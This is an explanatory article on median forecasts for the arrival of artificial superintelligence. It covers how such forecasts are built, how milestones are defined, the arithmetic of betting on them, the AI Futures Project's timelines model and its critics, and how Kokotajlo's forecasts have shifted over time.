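# Median forecasts for the arrival of artificial superintelligence, and the bets people make on them

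## What a median forecast of superintelligence states, and how a bet expresses a probability

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. As of December 2026 nobody has built it, and people who study AI disagree about when anybody will. Many of them still publish a date, usually a median, meaning that the forecaster thinks superintelligence is as likely as not to have arrived by then. Some forecasters also bet money on their dates or challenge others to bet. Interpreting a forecast or a bet takes a little probability theory and more care about definitions, because forecasters use "superintelligence" and the names of lesser milestones in different senses.

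### A probability spread over years

A forecaster who is unsure when an event will happen can give each year a probability. Adding these up from the present to a given date gives the cumulative probability, which is the chance that the event will have happened by then. The median is the date at which the cumulative probability reaches 50%, and the lower and upper quartiles are the dates at which it reaches 25% and 75%. The mode is the single most likely year, which can differ from the median. If a forecaster thinks superintelligence may never arrive, the cumulative probability levels off below 100%, and if it levels off below 50%, there is no median.

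In a symmetrical distribution, the mode and the median are the same. Forecasts of AI are seldom symmetrical, because the event cannot happen earlier than today but could be delayed by decades. The philosopher Toby Ord's essay *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in March 2026, illustrates this with a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Kokotajlo was then forecasting when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year was 2028, but he put the chance of arrival by then at only 27%. Each later year added less probability than 2028 did, so the total did not reach 50% until 2030, his median.

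Ord also divides the same forecast by US presidential terms: 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. These add up to 63% by January 2033 and 76% by January 2037. The lower quartile therefore falls late in 2028, about two years before the median, and the upper quartile falls in about 2036, about six years after it. A tenth of the probability lies beyond 2050.

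One commenter on *Broad Timelines* explains the gap between mode and median by comparing a forecast to a project plan. The planned steps might add up to four months, but the sensible estimate is six, because some delay is likely even though no particular delay is. Similarly, a forecaster's most likely scenario is the one in which little goes wrong, so the median date is later than the date in that scenario.

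Confusing the two statistics has caused real trouble. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists newspapers, *The Guardian* and *The Independent* among them, that set the group's old modal year beside a newer, median-based date. As the mode comes earlier in a skewed distribution, such a comparison makes forecasters appear to have postponed their dates by more than they had. (The scenario *AI 2027* took its name from an early, plausible year; its authors never said they were confident of it.)

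Even a correctly labelled median doesn't show how widely the forecast is spread. Ord objects that most people treat a named year as the date after which they can complain that nothing has happened. Ord's own median is 2038, for AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. The central 80% of the distribution runs from 3 years to 100, which overlaps heavily with Kokotajlo's range. They differed more over the near term. Ord gave about a 20% chance within five years and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%, though for a somewhat different milestone. Another commenter on *Broad Timelines* suggests reporting the two quartiles along with the median, as American colleges do with the test scores of the students they admit. The spread is wider still for superintelligence itself. According to another comment on *Broad Timelines*,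 Kokotajlo's 10th and 90th percentiles were 2027 and 2195, and those of Eli Lifland, a colleague at the AI Futures Project, were 2028 and 2165.

### Milestones on the way to superintelligence

The oldest and loosest milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most cognitive work. Ord compares it to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can sensibly plan to be inside the cloud and later above it, but once the mist closes in they will argue about whether they have entered. People have already begun to argue about whether AI has reached AGI, and in February 2026 a piece in *Nature* argued that existing AI already had.

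For this reason the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) largely gives up the term and works with narrower milestones. Its definitions, with plainer wording that the group adopted during 2026, run in this order:

| Milestone | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | On 5% of the company's computing power, the AI alone is as productive as the human coders would be without AI |
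| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | On 1% of the computing power, the AI chooses and interprets experiments as well as a staff made up entirely of researchers equal to the best one; it also qualifies as an AC |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | The AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and so could automate all white-collar work | Given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US |
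| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | The AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | It could do those same jobs at a level twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional |

"Twice as far" has a definite meaning here. The AI Futures Project converts skill into a percentile of the relevant population, imagined as a limitless sample of people, and then into standard deviations above the median on a normal curve. Write s for that score. Superintelligence arrives when

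s(ASI) − s(best human) = 2 × [s(best human) − s(median professional)].

The median professional scores zero, so the AI must score three times as high as the best human. If the best practitioner is one in a million, or about 4.75 standard deviations above the median, superintelligence would be about 14 standard deviations above it. No test could measure this directly, but the formula shows that the group's bar for ASI is well above "better than any human", a standard that TED-AI already comes close to meeting.

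The time between the milestones is also uncertain. Forecasters use "takeoff" for the period in which AI advances from automating AI research to superintelligence. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, some takeoffs last months and others stall until companies can buy more computing power. In December 2025 Lifland put the chance of getting from AC to ASI in under three years at 60%. A forecaster can therefore name one year for automated research and a much later one for superintelligence without inconsistency. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 10, 2026) reports that all of its forecasters thought a Superhuman AI Researcher likely to arrive during 2027, and that their probabilities for TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. Those who gave less than 50% would name 2027 for the first milestone and a later year for the second.

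Two people can also name different years for superintelligence while agreeing about everything that will happen. Suppose both expect automated AI research in 2027, TED-AI in 2028 and ASI, on the strict definition, in 2030. One says 2027 because they use "superintelligence" as Zvi Mowshowitz did on the blog thezvi in November 2026, to cover both SAR and TED-AI. The other uses the strict definition and says 2030. Mowshowitz adds that people also use "timelines" for the time until an effect in the physical world, until human decisions can no longer change the outcome, until AI is visibly in charge, or until everyone is dead.

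The wording of a question can shift a single group's median forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, finds this gap hard to explain, because occupations are made up of tasks. Perhaps the respondents imagined that people would go on employing human priests whatever machines could do. Or perhaps they had not thought hard about either question, and that possibility is a reason to be wary of both dates.

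A median can also be conditional. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) explains that the group now forecasts what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. The November forecasts likewise assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 60% chance by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down, and a 30% chance to a slowdown long enough to push it past that date. The unconditional chance is then 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, so the conditional median falls before the end of 2028 and the unconditional median falls after it. A bet pays out on what actually happens, unless its terms provide otherwise.

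### The Metaculus definition

Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, has a question about superintelligent AI that at least one public betting offer uses as its standard. Under the question's definition, an AI is superintelligent if it can perform any task that humans could perform in 2021 at least as well as the best humans in the field. The examples include physical tasks, such as top-level sport and preparing and serving food, as well as psychotherapy, original art, software design and scientific insights worthy of a Nobel Prize.

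Two provisions make this standard easier to meet. The AI may design other systems to do the tasks, such as one robot to play football and another to perform brain surgery. It may also take up to, but not including, seven days to learn or invent the capacity for any task it can't already do, with access to the internet and with computing power and other resources like those of its contemporaries. The wording doesn't make entirely clear whether a design for a football-playing robot would be enough or whether the robot must be playing within the week. Because the tasks are fixed as of 2021, the standard doesn't rise as people invent new kinds of work.

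The Metaculus definition of ASI covers more tasks than the AI Futures Project's but sets a lower bar for performance. It includes physical tasks and covers "any" task, while the other covers "virtually all" cognitive ones, so failure at a single sport could delay the Metaculus event. But the AI only has to equal the best humans, which is roughly the level of TED-AI with robots added. An AI could therefore far surpass every living scientist and programmer, meet the strictly cognitive definition, and still fail the Metaculus one because it lacked a good enough robot. Someone who expects such an AI in 2028 might reasonably give the Metaculus event a later date.

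Metaculus has a separate question about AGI, and as of February 2026 its forecasters averaged a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. 80,000 Hours objects that the question's four conditions are too strict, because they require general robotic abilities, and also too lax, because they don't require long independent projects or new scientific ideas. An AI might meet all four and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The order of milestones in the table therefore holds only within one forecaster's set of definitions, and AGI as Metaculus defines it may come after TED-AI.

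Exact wording has a drawback too. When a reader of *Broad Timelines* wanted measurable milestones, Ord replied that a precise threshold such as 99% of remote jobs draws attention to the last 1%, some of which people may reserve for humans because of legal responsibility or personal relationships. Those jobs have little to do with how powerful AI has become. For planning, Ord is probably right to prefer a vague milestone that tracks what matters, but a bet needs a precise one because somebody has to decide who won. That decision is called the resolution. For the Metaculus question, it depends on a consensus in the media and among historians, which may form some time after the AI first has the abilities.

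### What a bet reveals

A bet turns a probability into a decision. Let a person stake an amount a against another person's stake b, and let p be the chance of winning. The expected gain is the chance of winning times the other's stake, less the chance of losing times one's own:

p × b − (1 − p) × a.

Setting this to zero and solving for p gives the break-even probability:

p = a / (a + b),

one's own stake divided by the sum of both stakes. Anybody who thinks the chance of winning is higher than this expects to profit from the bet, and anybody who thinks it lower expects to lose. For common odds the figures are:

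| Odds | Own stake | Other's stake | Own break-even | Other's break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even money | $1,000 | $1,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 to 1 | $1,000 | $3,000 | 25% | 75% |
| 10 to 1 | $1,000 | $10,000 | 9.1% | 90.9% |

The two break-even figures in each row add up to 100%, so both people can expect to gain whenever the odds correspond to a probability between theirs. Suppose one person thinks superintelligence is 60% likely by some date and the other thinks it is 20% likely. If each stakes $1,000, the believer expects to gain $200 and the doubter $600. If the believer instead stakes $400 against the doubter's $600, which corresponds to a probability of 40%, each expects to gain $200.

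Accepting a bet reveals only a bound on a person's probability. Someone who takes the early side at 3 to 1 has shown only that their probability is above 25%, and someone who refuses has shown, at most, that theirs is not comfortably above 25%. Narrowing the range takes several offers at different odds.

The value of a bet that superintelligence will arrive by a deadline depends on the cumulative probability at that deadline. In March 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 27% probability that AI at the level of top experts would arrive by the end of 2028. By that forecast, an even-money bet on arrival would have been a bad one, although 2028 was the most likely year. At 3 to 1 the same bet would have been barely worth taking, with an expected gain of 8 cents per dollar staked, while at 10 to 1 the expected gain would have been nearly $2. His probability for January 2033 was 63%, so an even-money bet with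 that deadline would have been attractive. The median is, in effect, the deadline at which a forecaster is indifferent to an even-money bet.

All this assumes that the loser pays and that a dollar is worth as much to the bettor after winning as after losing. Neither assumption is safe for a bet on superintelligence. Even if both held, a bet that runs for years would raise two ordinary questions about money.

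Inflation reduces what a fixed prize can buy. At 3% a year, goods that cost $10,000 today will cost about $11,255 in four years. Bettors usually correct for this by multiplying the payment by the ratio of the consumer price index in the month of resolution to the index when the bet began. If the loser pays the winner at the end, inflation reduces the value of both stakes equally and doesn't change the break-even probability, so indexing only keeps the bet at its intended size. Indexing matters far more when one side pays years before the other.

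The other is the return forgone. If both people hand their stakes to a third party for n years, each gives up what the money could have earned elsewhere at a yearly return r. Winning now has to make up for that as well, and the break-even probability rises to

p = a × (1 + r)^n / (a + b).

With a 5% return and four years, the multiplier is about 1.22. A bettor then needs a 61% chance of winning at even money instead of 50%, a 30% chance at 3 to 1, and an 11% chance at 10 to 1. If the stakes are held in an account that earns the same 5% and the winner keeps the interest, the original formula applies. If the stakes earn nothing, both sides need the higher chance of winning, and there are no odds at which two people whose probabilities differ by less than about 22 percentage points can both expect to gain.

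## How the AI Futures Project calculates a date for superintelligence

The AI Futures Project has given the most detailed public account of how to reach an early date for superintelligence. Its members have published their equations, their guess for each input and, since December 2025, a website where anyone can change the guesses and see how the date changes. They first estimate when AI will take over the coding at a leading AI company, then how long it will need to take over the rest of AI research, and then how fast an AI that does its own research will improve. An error in any of these estimates affects the date for superintelligence.

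### Two methods from April 2025

The first version of the calculation, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), came out with the scenario *AI 2027*. It estimated the arrival date of a "superhuman coder", a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder that the group uses now. A superhuman coder would have to run 30 times as many agents as a company has research engineers, using 5% of the company's computing power, and each agent would have to finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

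Lifland and Jurkovic's simpler method extends the trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates how long skilled people need for various tasks and then sets AI the same tasks. An AI's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds 80% of the time. In March 2025 this was 15 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but about every 3.5 months since the start of 2024. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% range from 2.5 to 9 months.

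Nobody can measure the time horizon that a superhuman coder would need, so Jurkovic and Lifland had to guess it. Jurkovic's central guess was a month and a half of working time. Lifland's was ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Lifland thought six months would be enough on a company's real work, and treated that as equivalent to ten years on METR's kind of task. They also had to guess whether the time horizon would keep doubling at the same pace. Lifland gave a 45% chance that it would, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more. They then made two small adjustments, one for making the AI cheap and fast enough and one for the lead that a company's internal models have over its released ones.

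The other method, "benchmarks and gaps", starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which people given eight hours typically score 0.66. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6 when it could submit the best of many attempts. An S-shaped curve fitted to past record scores reached 1.5, roughly the level of the best humans, some time in 2026. Because an AI that good at RE-Bench would still fall short of a working engineer, the forecasters listed what it would lack and estimated how many months of progress at the 2024 pace would close each gap. Professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch gave their own figures.

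| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made tests and feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialised knowledge | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

Lifland's medians add up to about 43 months and FutureSearch's to about 75. The calendar time would be shorter, because the forecasters expected AI to speed up research as the gaps closed. Lifland assumed that a superhuman coder would multiply the pace of algorithmic progress by 8.5, with an 80% range from 2.5 to 40.

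A simulation turns such ranges into a median. It draws one value for each uncertain input, calculates the date those values imply, and repeats this thousands of times. The median is the date by which half the runs have reached the milestone. With Lifland's inputs, the median was August 2027 for the trend method and December 2028 for the gap method. With FutureSearch's inputs, the gap method gave 2032.

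*Comments on AI 2027* objects that lists of gaps have been unreliable in the past, because people keep discovering new gaps after AI closes the old ones. Someone replied that earlier benchmarks were more obviously different from real coding, but conceded that people once thought of chess in the same way. The last row of the table is meant to allow time for undiscovered gaps, and FutureSearch allowed almost three times as long as Lifland.

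### From a time horizon to an Automated Coder

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 begins with the time-horizon trend and aims at the Automated Coder. A stripped-down version of this first stage fits on one line. If H is the present time horizon, H* is the one an Automated Coder needs, and d is the doubling time, then

time to Automated Coder = d × log₂(H* / H).

Take the 15 minutes of March 2025 for H and one working year, or 2,000 hours, for H*. Kokotajlo adopted a requirement of one year in April 2026, having previously used three, as AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records. From 15 minutes to 2,000 hours is a factor of 8,000, which takes 13 doublings. Counting from the start of March 2025, the doubling time then fixes the date:

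| Doubling time at the start | If it stays constant | If each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | October 2032 | July 2029 |
| 5.5 months | February 2031 | August 2028 |
| 4.5 months | January 2030 | December 2027 |
| 4 months | July 2029 | August 2027 |
| 3.5 months | December 2028 | May 2027 |

If the doubling time is constant, adding a month to it delays the Automated Coder by 13 months. The date also depends on the required horizon. In December 2025 Lifland put this at about 125 years, which adds seven doublings. At 4.5 months each, they would move the date from January 2030 to September 2032. But if each doubling takes a tenth less time than the one before, the same seven add only six months. Even infinitely many doublings would then take no more than 45 months, so the required horizon has little effect on the dates in the right-hand column.

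The full model replaces calendar time with effective compute, the computing power used to train the leading AI multiplied by a factor for how efficiently the software uses it. The AI Futures Project gives two reasons: spending on chips and researchers can't keep growing at its present rate, which would slow the trend, and AI that helps with research would speed it up. A team member describes the steps in the comments on the LessWrong post of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The model works out how much effective compute has gone with each past time horizon, then extends that relationship to the horizon required for an Automated Coder to estimate the effective compute it needs. The model then uses a curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do, which is set to 100% at that amount of effective compute and fitted to the team's estimate of how much AI speeds up coding today.

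AI that can do half of all coding tasks doesn't make half of the programmers redundant, or double the speed of coding. The model treats coding as a large number of tasks that can stand in for one another only slightly. If Gᵢ is the labour on task i, human and AI together, total coding labour is

L = (∫ Gᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −2.

The negative exponent gives the most weight to whichever tasks have the least labour. If AI could do half of the tasks at unlimited speed and all the human programmers moved to the other half, total coding labour would rise to 2.8 times its previous level. But adding programmers has diminishing returns, so the model takes roughly the square root of that figure, and coding would go about 1.7 times as fast.

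### Whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially

The difference between the two columns of dates is the most disputed part of the calculation. Lifland defended the faster growth in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026). He argues that some future AI will beat the best human at tasks of every length, so its time horizon will be infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so the real curve must at some point grow faster than an exponential. He also argues that an AI must learn many new skills to progress from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks, but very few to progress from hundred-year projects to five-hundred-year ones.

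The argument from infinity shows, at most, that the curve must bend eventually, not when. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked whether someone with different intuitions could fit the same past data and put the infinite horizon in 2045 instead of 2027. Lifland called this an unavoidable problem for now. By then Lifland's confidence in faster-than-exponential growth had risen from 45% in April 2025 to 90%. To decide how fast the growth would be, Lifland had written down how much harder each jump in task length seemed than the next, without looking at how the answers would affect the forecast, and had then given some weight to the past trend.

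If AI is getting better at long work in particular, its success rate should fall less steeply as tasks get longer. Lifland conceded that this doesn't seem to be happening yet.

Filan also raised the problem that METR times only the people who succeed at a task. If one person in 10,000 can do a task in an hour, it counts as a one-hour task. An AI that completes such tasks 30% of the time then has a 50% horizon below one hour, even though it does better than nearly everybody. Lifland agreed, and would rather define a task's length as the time a typical person for the job would take to finish it if they kept at it. That definition would be better, but nobody can observe that time for a task that takes a century. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher who commented on the December post, doubted that even a three-year horizon has a clear meaning, and called three years or 125 "complete overkill" for moving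 the bottleneck from coding to experiments. Kokotajlo agreed about the 125 years.

Others questioned using time horizons to predict when an Automated Coder will arrive. One commenter pointed out that even if horizons grow faster than effective compute would suggest, an Automated Coder might still need as much compute as before. The AI Futures Project replied that a very long time horizon is direct evidence that an AI can replace programmers. That reply is reasonable if the horizon is measured on tasks like a programmer's real work, but weaker if it comes from extending a curve far beyond the tasks that METR has.

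Commenters also disagreed about whether to extrapolate progress over time. One argued that a straight line against time would have predicted progress in computer chips better than a line against investment, and would probably do so for AI. Another asked why a moderate change in investment shouldn't alter the trend somewhat, if a massive change would break it. A third cited a comparison of 62 technologies in which cumulative production predicted costs slightly better than time did.

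Finally, the recent doublings may make the trend look faster than it is. From 2024 AI companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. They started from so low a base that they could multiply it many times at little cost, but they can't do that again. Kokotajlo thought in December 2025 that this was the more likely explanation of the speed-up, and he expected growth to fall back towards its long-run average. Lifland replied to a commenter that a median doubling time of 5.5 months, slower than the latest trend, already allowed for this. Three months later the group shortened its estimate of the doubling time to between 4 and 4.5 months.

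Assuming a constant doubling time moves the forecast later by an amount that depends on whose other inputs one uses. It moved Kokotajlo's model date for an Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034, or to 2030 if the doubling time was four months. Kwa found that changing this one assumption could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

### Research taste and the feedback loop

An AI company with unlimited programmers would still have to decide which experiments to run and wait for computers to run them. By Lifland's recollection, unlimited coding labour makes research only about 15 times faster in the model, with a 90% range from 2 to about 200. The second stage therefore concerns research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. The model measures taste as value per experiment, so a researcher with twice the taste gets twice as much from the same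 computers.

The model sets the research taste of the median researcher at a leading company to 1 and that of the best, about one in a thousand, to 3.7. In between, taste rises by a constant percentage with each standard deviation of skill. AI's taste rises on the same scale as its effective compute grows, and AI replaces every researcher whose taste it exceeds. The model averages taste over the whole staff, so the gain is small at first, while AI is replacing only the weakest researchers. The stage ends when AI matches the best researcher and becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher.

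With taste written as T and the rate of experiments, which depends on both coding labour and computing power, as X, research effort is R = T × X. Software efficiency S then grows according to

dS/dt ∝ S^(1−β) × R.

The exponent β represents how quickly ideas become harder to find. With the median values in the December model, β is 0.315, so a tenfold gain in efficiency requires cumulative research to roughly double (10^0.315 ≈ 2.1).

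In the third stage AI does all the research, and the gain feeds back. Better software makes a more capable AI, which has better taste, which improves the software faster. Let each tenfold gain in efficiency raise research effort by a factor of 10^M through taste alone. R is then proportional to S^M, and substituting this into the equation gives a growth rate of

(dS/dt) / S ∝ S^(M−β).

Without any additional chips, growth accelerates as the software improves if M is greater than β, and slows down if M is smaller. The median value of M was 0.248. At that value, software ten times as efficient would make the choice of experiments only 1.8 times as productive, while the next tenfold gain would need 2.1 times as much research, so better choices of experiments alone can't sustain accelerating growth.

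The same quantities show how quickly things speed up or slow down. Each doubling of research speed takes b times as long as the previous one, where

b = 2^(β/M − 1).

With the median values, b is 1.2, up from about 0.7 in the *AI 2027* version. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take about 19 months when b is 0.7 and 13 years when b is 1.2. At 0.7, the total would never exceed 20 months, however many doublings there were. Small changes in M or β can therefore lengthen a takeoff from months to many years, or shorten it by as much. In simulations using Lifland's ranges, b was below 1 in 38% of runs and below 0.7 in 17%.

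The model's actual takeoff is faster than 13 years because companies keep adding chips and coding continues to improve. The middle simulation still took five years to get from an Automated Coder to superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo both overrode that result with their own forecasts of two years or less, partly because the model leaves out AI that designs and manufactures chips.

The evidence behind the inputs varies a great deal:

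| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Time horizons of released models | METR's measurements |
| Present doubling time | METR's measurements, with a judgement about how much recent models should count |
| Time horizon of an Automated Coder | Judgement |
| Change in length from one doubling to the next | Judgement, with a loose check against the past |
| Present speed-up of coding | Judgement from surveys and experiments |
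| Best researcher's taste compared with the median | Surveys |
| How fast AI's taste improves | The speed at which AI passed from median to top human level in other fields |
| β | A fit to the history of AI since about 2012 |
| Distance from the best AI research to the best work of every kind | A very rough conversion |

The last row matters most for superintelligence and has the least support. The model tracks skill at AI research in detail, then converts it into general ability using a translation its authors call very rough. An AI might become superb at choosing machine-learning experiments but remain ordinary at law or diplomacy, and the model includes little information about how likely that is.

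Critics have also questioned the notion of taste. One commenter described it as experience that researchers build up by running experiments and that loses value as the field moves on. On this view, an AI can't improve its taste just by growing more capable. It has to keep running experiments, and computing power limits how many it can run. Kwa wondered whether a mind nine standard deviations above the median would find ideas 50 times as good, as the formula implies. The AI Futures Project cited a survey of 12 people whose answers suggested that the gain per standard deviation is about constant from the median researcher to the best. The project also sets a ceiling on taste far above that range. But the third stage takes place between the best human researcher and the ceiling, a region that neither the survey nor any other data covers.

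Subtracting one milestone's median date from the next also gives a misleading estimate of the time between them. When Lifland spoke to AXRP, before an update in April 2026, the medians were about 2032 for an Automated Coder and 2035 for TED-AI, yet the median time between them was only about 15 months. The time until an Automated Coder and the time from then until TED-AI both have a long tail of slow outcomes, so the median total is longer than the sum of the two medians.

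### Why the December 2025 dates came later

To compare the two models, the group ran both with Lifland's median inputs for the same milestone, the superhuman coder. The *AI 2027* trend method gave January 2027 with shrinking doublings and September 2028 with constant ones, while the new model gave December 2031. These are the differences of roughly three to five years that the authors report. They break down the larger one as follows:

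| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | About 2 years |
| New estimates for the inputs, mostly about time horizons | About 1 year |
| Slower growth in chips and staff | About 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | About 1 year |

The two-year item was mainly a correction. The old model had assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast for as long as the doubling lasted. This ignored that discoveries get harder to make. Lifland gave AXRP the example of an AI that makes research a million times faster but works on algorithms already close to perfect. It would make little progress, although the same AI would transform research today. Lifland had already corrected for some of this in May 2025, after suggestions from Peter Johnson, and moved the trend method's median from August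 2027 to February 2029.

Because of a programming mistake, the old model also overestimated how much AI would speed up progress between the present and the arrival of the superhuman coder. In an example from Lifland and Jurkovic, AI speeds up progress 1.1 times now and 8.5 times when the superhuman coder arrives. Halfway there, the speed-up should have been 1.87, but the code produced 3.06. This mistake alone moved the gap method's median about nine months earlier.

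In the meantime, a critic writing as titotal had published a long attack on the *AI 2027* forecasts. Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and changed the model, but rejected the view that such modelling has little value. The record supports part of each position. Publication allowed outsiders to find the mistakes. But the authors say that fixing the model changed their views more than the new evidence from 2025 did, and a method whose results can move by five years when its makers correct it should have wide error bars. Lifland agreed, and added about a year and a half to the new model's median to account for unknown mistakes and data shortages.

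### What the August 2026 version added

By 2026 the best AI models were nearing the limit of what METR's tasks could measure, and the authors still disagreed about the time horizon an Automated Coder would need. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* therefore introduced two other ways to estimate the date.

The one the authors prefer uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 is the part that grows. In the simple version it doubles at a constant rate. With u for present uplift, u* for uplift at the Automated Coder and d for the doubling time,

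time to Automated Coder = d × log₂[(u* − 1) / (u − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a final uplift of 20. The uplift's excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, that gives May 2028. A doubling time of three and a half months would move the date to November 2027, and one of seven months would move it to February 2029.

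Choosing the endpoint is much less of a problem than it was with time horizons. Using the full model's value of 32 for uplift at the Automated Coder, instead of 20, delays the simple calculation's date by less than four months. The weakness is the starting point, because staff surveys and experiments give very different values for present uplift. The calculation gives a date of May 2029 for the Automated Coder if present uplift is 1.2, and September 2027 if it is 4.

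In the full model, uplift accelerates slightly because the curve for the share of tasks that AI can do levels off above 100%. If it levelled off at exactly 100%, some coding tasks would always remain for humans, which the authors consider unrealistic.

The other new anchor is revenue. The model relates the leading developer's annual revenue to a general index of AI capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. So far, a tenfold rise in revenue has gone with a 15-point rise in the index. The AI Futures Project extends this relationship and guesses what revenue a company would have when it first achieved an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to count, but it depends on capability and also on prices, profit margins and how many chips a company sets aside for customers. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the project's median for current growth was only five- to sevenfold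 a year because it expected a slowdown soon.

Each author weights the three anchors, and the model mixes the results. Kokotajlo's three anchors gave almost the same date, which he took as a reason for somewhat more confidence. That reason is fairly weak, because he chose the inputs for all three and already had an opinion about the answer, and he and his co-authors acknowledged that they may have been biased without noticing. A further check outside the model used the group's own grading, which put events at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At 75%, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

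In the earlier version, a better algorithm improved the leading AI at once. The August version also simulates the training of a new model, which a company must complete before it benefits from the algorithm. Because training takes time and chips, this makes the fastest takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, another author, suspected that other delays of this kind were missing, so in a quarter of cases he imposed a minimum of six months between an Automated Coder and TED-AI. He also capped the slowest takeoffs in most cases, since AI would probably help to make more chips. Early results from an unpublished test of research taste led Lifland to raise the best researcher's advantage from 3.7 to 4 and to assume that AI's taste improves about a tenth faster, both of which speed up the takeoff.

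All of these dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before August, the group had not been clear about this. Its supplementary material implied an allowance for deliberate slowdowns, but some authors had explicitly assumed none. A small part of any difference between the August dates and earlier ones may therefore come from a change in the question. In 2025, by contrast, FutureSearch's forecasters set their date about a year later than the model's because governments might intervene, companies might suffer setbacks, and developers might not prioritize automating coding, according to *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*.

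In November 2026 METR estimated how much AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic. The estimate was far higher than Lifland and colleagues had expected from their model, and within days they moved their forecast dates earlier. They warned that they might have made modelling errors in their hurry, though probably none that would undermine the main conclusions.

### A simpler model

Kwa thought that the AI Futures Model, with 33 parameters, was too complicated and leaned too heavily on time horizons, and built an alternative with eight. It appears in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It has no time horizons and no separate measure of research taste. If f is the share of AI research that AI can do, L the number of human researchers and C the computing power, software efficiency grows as

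dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β),

where α and ζ set the returns to labour and computing power. People do only the tasks that AI can't, so their labour on those tasks rises as f approaches 1. The share f follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of effective compute and never quite reaches 100%. In January 2026, on Kwa's assumptions, it was between a quarter and a half, which corresponds to a speed-up of between 1.33 and 2 times.

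Several of these choices should make the date later, especially leaving out faster-than-exponential growth in ability. The median date for automating 99% of AI research was still 2032, and by 2035 research output in most simulations had grown to 300 to 3,000 times its starting level. Only a combination of strongly diminishing returns and slow automation pushed the date beyond 2036. So a forecast in the early 2030s doesn't depend on the disputed faster-than-exponential growth in time horizons, at least for the automation of research.

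Kwa spent only about 15 hours building and writing up the model. Its inputs are educated guesses, partly drawn from other models of the same kind, and it assumes that chips and staff keep growing rapidly until 2029. Kwa also doubts that anyone can test it on the past, because AI did so little research before 2025. The model stops before takeoff and leaves out superhuman research taste, which drives the fastest route to superintelligence in the AI Futures Model. Its 2032 date therefore supports the first half of the AI Futures Model's calculation but leaves the second half, from automated research to superintelligence, without a comparable check.

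## Forecasters who expect superintelligence before 2030, and how their medians have moved

In January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo gave AGI an even chance of arriving by December 2030, and Eli Lifland gave it an even chance by January 2035. Ten months later both expected AI to take over AI research during 2027. They are probably the best-known forecasters of early superintelligence, and they have published their past medians with reasons for most of the changes. The reasons matter because a forecaster may change a median after news about AI, but also after finding a mistake or talking to somebody.

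### From 2070 to 2027

Kokotajlo started following AI in about 2013. His first recorded forecast, in 2018, was a 30% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, which AI Futures Project interprets as a median of about 2070. Early in 2020 he raised that chance to 40%, which suggests a median of about 2050, and that November he gave an even chance that the point of no return would come by 2030. In August 2021 his median was 2029. It fell to 2027 after he joined OpenAI in 2022 and stayed there until early 2025.

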